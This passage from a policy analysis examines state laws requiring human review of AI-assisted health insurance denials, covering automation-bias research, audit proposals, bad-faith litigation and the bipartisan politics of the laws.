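A five-minute review would take 250 times as long as the reviews Cigna's doctors carried out, but an insurer could probably afford it. If a reviewer costs $150 an hour (an assumed figure), five minutes comes to $12.50 per denial. Cigna expected to save about $2.4 million a year by denying some 17,800 claims for one nerve test, or roughly $135 per claim. A five-minute minimum would have forced Cigna to hire more doctors, but it would have kept most of that saving and still had a financial reason to deny the test.

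Cases also differ too much for a fixed minimum to work well. Five minutes may be plenty for a vitamin D test and far too little for Ana, whose records could run to hundreds of pages. Schwarcz expects that a minimum would lead reviewers to watch the clock. He finds similar faults in the other obvious measures, because meaningful review is "a quality of cognition, not of procedure". An insurer can give reviewers the full file, but they may not read it. A low rate of disagreement with the software could mean that the reviewers are passive or that the software is accurate. Generative AI can write the explanation that is supposed to prove a person did the thinking.

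Schwarcz calls the federal rule for Medicare Advantage the "most instructive failure" to draw the line, and he is right that the rule doesn't define review or say how Medicare would measure it. He also suggests that even 1.2 seconds of a physician's attention might technically satisfy Medicare's later guidance, which says an algorithm can't be the sole basis for a decision. That seems too pessimistic, because the rule also requires insurers to consider each patient's circumstances, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds.

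### When the computer answers first

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion, even a wrong one. Little direct evidence exists on how strongly it affects insurers' reviewers. No studies compare denial rates or wrongful denials in AI-assisted and traditional review, according to HIT Consultant's account of the Stanford research by Mello and colleagues. The closest evidence comes from doctors making diagnoses.

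In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with advice from a chatbot. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI that covered the chatbot's weaknesses, and they were free to ignore its advice. For half of them, the researchers planted mistakes in the advice on three of the six cases. These doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors.

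In an earlier experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%. This supports the rules in Illinois and Maryland that the reviewer must come from the same or a similar field, although even the most experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong.

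These were small experiments, and the researchers planted the errors, so the size of the effect may not carry over to insurance. Reviewing a request also differs from making a diagnosis, because the requesting doctor has already argued the patient's side. On the other hand, the radiologists had no production targets and faced no discipline for disagreeing, while the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict allege that its staff had reason to fear such discipline.

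Schwarcz gives two other reasons to doubt a review that starts from the software's answer. People anchor on a number they have already seen, even if they try to discount it. Disagreeing also takes more work than agreeing, because the reviewer has to find reasons, write them down and take responsibility. He compares this with federal sentencing. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that a judge's miscalculation of the recommended sentencing range should ordinarily be corrected, even though the judge could impose the same sentence again. The recommendation matters because it influences the decision even though the decision-maker is formally free to reject it.

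Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Adding a person tended to help where people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt where the AI was better, partly because people overruled its correct answers. If an insurer's model were more accurate than its physicians, a rule requiring them to check it could produce more mistakes.

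Insurers publish too little about how accurate their models are to show which of these cases applies to coverage decisions. The type of mistake also matters. If software approves the clear cases and people review only the proposed denials, a reviewer who wrongly overrules the software makes the insurer pay for unnecessary care, while one who wrongly agrees with it leaves a patient like Ana without care she needs. A legislature could reasonably accept several unnecessary payments to avoid one wrongful denial.

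### Checking the reviewers

Supporters of the laws can answer that nobody needs to measure thought directly. Judges, auditors and doctors exercise judgment that others can't observe, and the usual remedy is to hold them accountable for it.

Naming the reviewer is an easy first step. A reviewer may read more carefully if the surgeon who ordered the care can call and ask about the decision, as in California. Names also let a regulator count each reviewer's denials. The Cigna medical director who denied about 60,000 claims in a month could have spent no more than ten seconds on each, even working full time on nothing else. A regulator could work that out from a list of denials with names and dates, without records of how long each file was open. Washington's notices give credentials but not names, so they would be much less useful for this.

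Arizona and Utah require the reviewer to use independent judgment, which is the right goal, but they give no test for it. A more practical rule would keep AI recommendations to deny away from the people reviewing complex requests, as Mello and colleagues suggest, and make insurers attest that they do this. Reviewers wouldn't anchor on a recommendation to deny because they wouldn't see it. The researchers accept that this would save insurers less time. The attestation is the weak point, since a regulator would still have to check whether it was true.

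Audits could show whether reviewers agree with the software because it is right or because they saw its recommendation before deciding, which Schwarcz considers impossible to tell from override rates alone. Suppose a program recommends denying 10,000 requests, and the insurer hides the recommendation for 500 of them, chosen at random, so that reviewers see only the patients' records. If reviewers deny 95% of the requests with a visible recommendation and 93% of the others, the software has little influence and is probably picking out cases that physicians would refuse anyway. If they deny only 60% of the others, seeing the recommendation accounts for about 35 percentage points of the denial rate. With 500 cases, chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large.

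None of the six measures in the table requires such a test, and a right to inspect software may not include a right to order one. But an insurer confident in its reviewers could run the test at little cost, and a regulator could ask why it hadn't. Colorado's audit logs would make the results easier to verify.

A test like this measures influence, not accuracy, and reviewers working alone also make mistakes. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, therefore wants regulators to make sure that coverage software is safe before any insurer uses it, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* (2026). KFF notes a related suggestion that the Food and Drug Administration review these tools as it does AI in medical devices. A federal check could cover the software behind self-insured plans, which state laws mostly can't, but it would do less to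 prevent misuse. For example, a model can predict the average nursing stay very well and still harm patients if managers treat the average as a limit.

Schwarcz himself would rely more on the courts. An insurer acts in "bad faith" when it unreasonably refuses or delays paying what it owes, and a policyholder can then recover more than the unpaid benefits. In almost every state, the policyholder must show that the denial was wrong. Washington is one of the few exceptions, because its courts allow a suit over a bad-faith investigation even if the insurer turns out to have been right. Schwarcz wants courts elsewhere to give more weight to how the insurer reached its decision, and to treat denials made without meaningful human review as strong evidence of bad faith.

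Courts would have some advantages over a statute. They can order an insurer to reveal how its staff work, rule against insurers in extreme cases, and wait to decide harder questions until they have seen more cases. One lawsuit could also cover many patients, because the questions about the software and the reviewers' instructions would be the same for everyone. Schwarcz concedes that this could lead to more litigation, higher premiums, and settlements by insurers who had done nothing wrong. He also thinks insurers might respond by using AI mainly to pay claims quickly. Lemonade, which sells home, car and other insurance, reports that about 55% of its claim approvals were fully automated by the end of 2025.

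The larger problem with his proposal is that, in health insurance, it would mainly help people who buy their own policies. Federal law blocks bad-faith suits over most employer coverage, including the plans that insurance companies underwrite.

### No measured effect on denials

No published study or state report appears to show that any of these laws has changed how often insurers deny care. The California and Illinois laws have been in force for almost two years, so the lack of evidence is starting to matter, but neither law requires the data needed to detect an effect.

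Washington will probably provide the first usable figures, but its first reports, due October 1, 2026, give only a baseline from before the law took effect. The next reports will cover 2026, when the law was in force for just over half the year. Insurers don't have to report on 2027, the law's first full year, until October 2028.

A change in those numbers would still be hard to interpret. Many insurers promised in 2025 to cut back on prior authorization, and new federal deadlines began to apply in 2026. Either could change the denial rate in any state, regardless of its laws.

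Researchers could address this problem by comparing fully insured plans with self-insured ones. The same insurer often handles claims for both in the same state, with the same staff and software, but the state law applies only to the fully insured plans. If denials fell among members of those plans after the law took effect and stayed the same among the others, the law would be the most likely explanation. The comparison could miss an effect if the insurer changed its procedures for everyone, because denials might then fall in both groups. State reports don't cover self-insured plans, so insurers or employers would have to share the data.

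The true effect may also be close to zero. Insurers in several states testified that a clinician already made every medical denial. If they were right, a law requiring one would change little. An unchanged denial rate could mean that the insurers were honest or that reviewers sign whatever the software proposes. The rate at which patients win their appeals would help distinguish these explanations, though few patients appeal.

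### Why both parties vote for human review

Washington's bill passed both chambers unanimously, and Florida's passed unanimously in the only chamber that voted on it. In Maryland, 135 legislators voted yes, according to FastDemocracy's *Health Insurance* (2025). The Texas House passed its bill 116–13. Colorado's law drew the most opposition of the five, with 15 House members voting against it. But 47 voted for it and the chamber had only 43 Democrats, so at least four Republicans must have supported it.

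Polls help explain this. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 63% of voters were "very" or "extremely" concerned about AI, including majorities in both parties. KFF Health News reported that a January 2026 KFF poll found widespread discontent over issues like prior authorization. Another KFF poll found that 77% of the public worried about the privacy of health information given to AI tools. A bill against AI denials targets two things that voters in both parties already dislike. But these polls don't measure support for any particular law, and people who worry about AI may be thinking of jobs or chatbots rather than insurance.

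Legislators also hear from groups representing doctors and hospitals, which have members in nearly every district. Washington's state medical and hospital associations helped write that state's bill. Maryland's hospitals offered "strong support" for HB 820 in testimony filed with the Maryland General Assembly. These groups have a financial interest, but they are far more popular witnesses than insurers. Insurers were also in a weak position to object, because a company that says it never lets AI deny care can't easily explain why a ban would hurt it.

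The justifications vary more than the rules do. Tina Orwall, the Democrat who sponsored Washington's bill, said physicians should decide because "they've taken an oath to do no harm", according to the Washington Senate Democrats. Ron DeSantis told Florida's legislature that technology should "reinforce our American values". The Colorado General Assembly declared in the preamble to its law that AI can't comprehend the human experience, including "grief, fear, hope".

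None of these is really a claim about accuracy, and research on fair procedures suggests why they appeal to people. Schwarcz draws on decades of work, much of it by the psychologist Tom Tyler, finding that people care about both whether they win and how an authority treats them. They want to be heard and respected, and to believe that the person deciding is neutral and means well. On this view, Ana would have a complaint even if 14 days in the facility had been medically right, because nobody listened to her doctor about the stairs. Human review could also benefit patients without changing denial rates, provided the reviewer reads the file.

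Legislators in both parties find it much easier to require human review than to make insurers produce the records that would show whether that review is meaningful. Texas senators removed the duty to disclose AI use before they passed their bill unanimously. Rhode Island's bill, which would have had regulators collect data on insurers' use of AI, passed only one chamber in 2025, although Democrats control both. In North Carolina, by contrast, a bill with a simple rule against using AI as the sole basis for a decision attracted considerable Republican interest.
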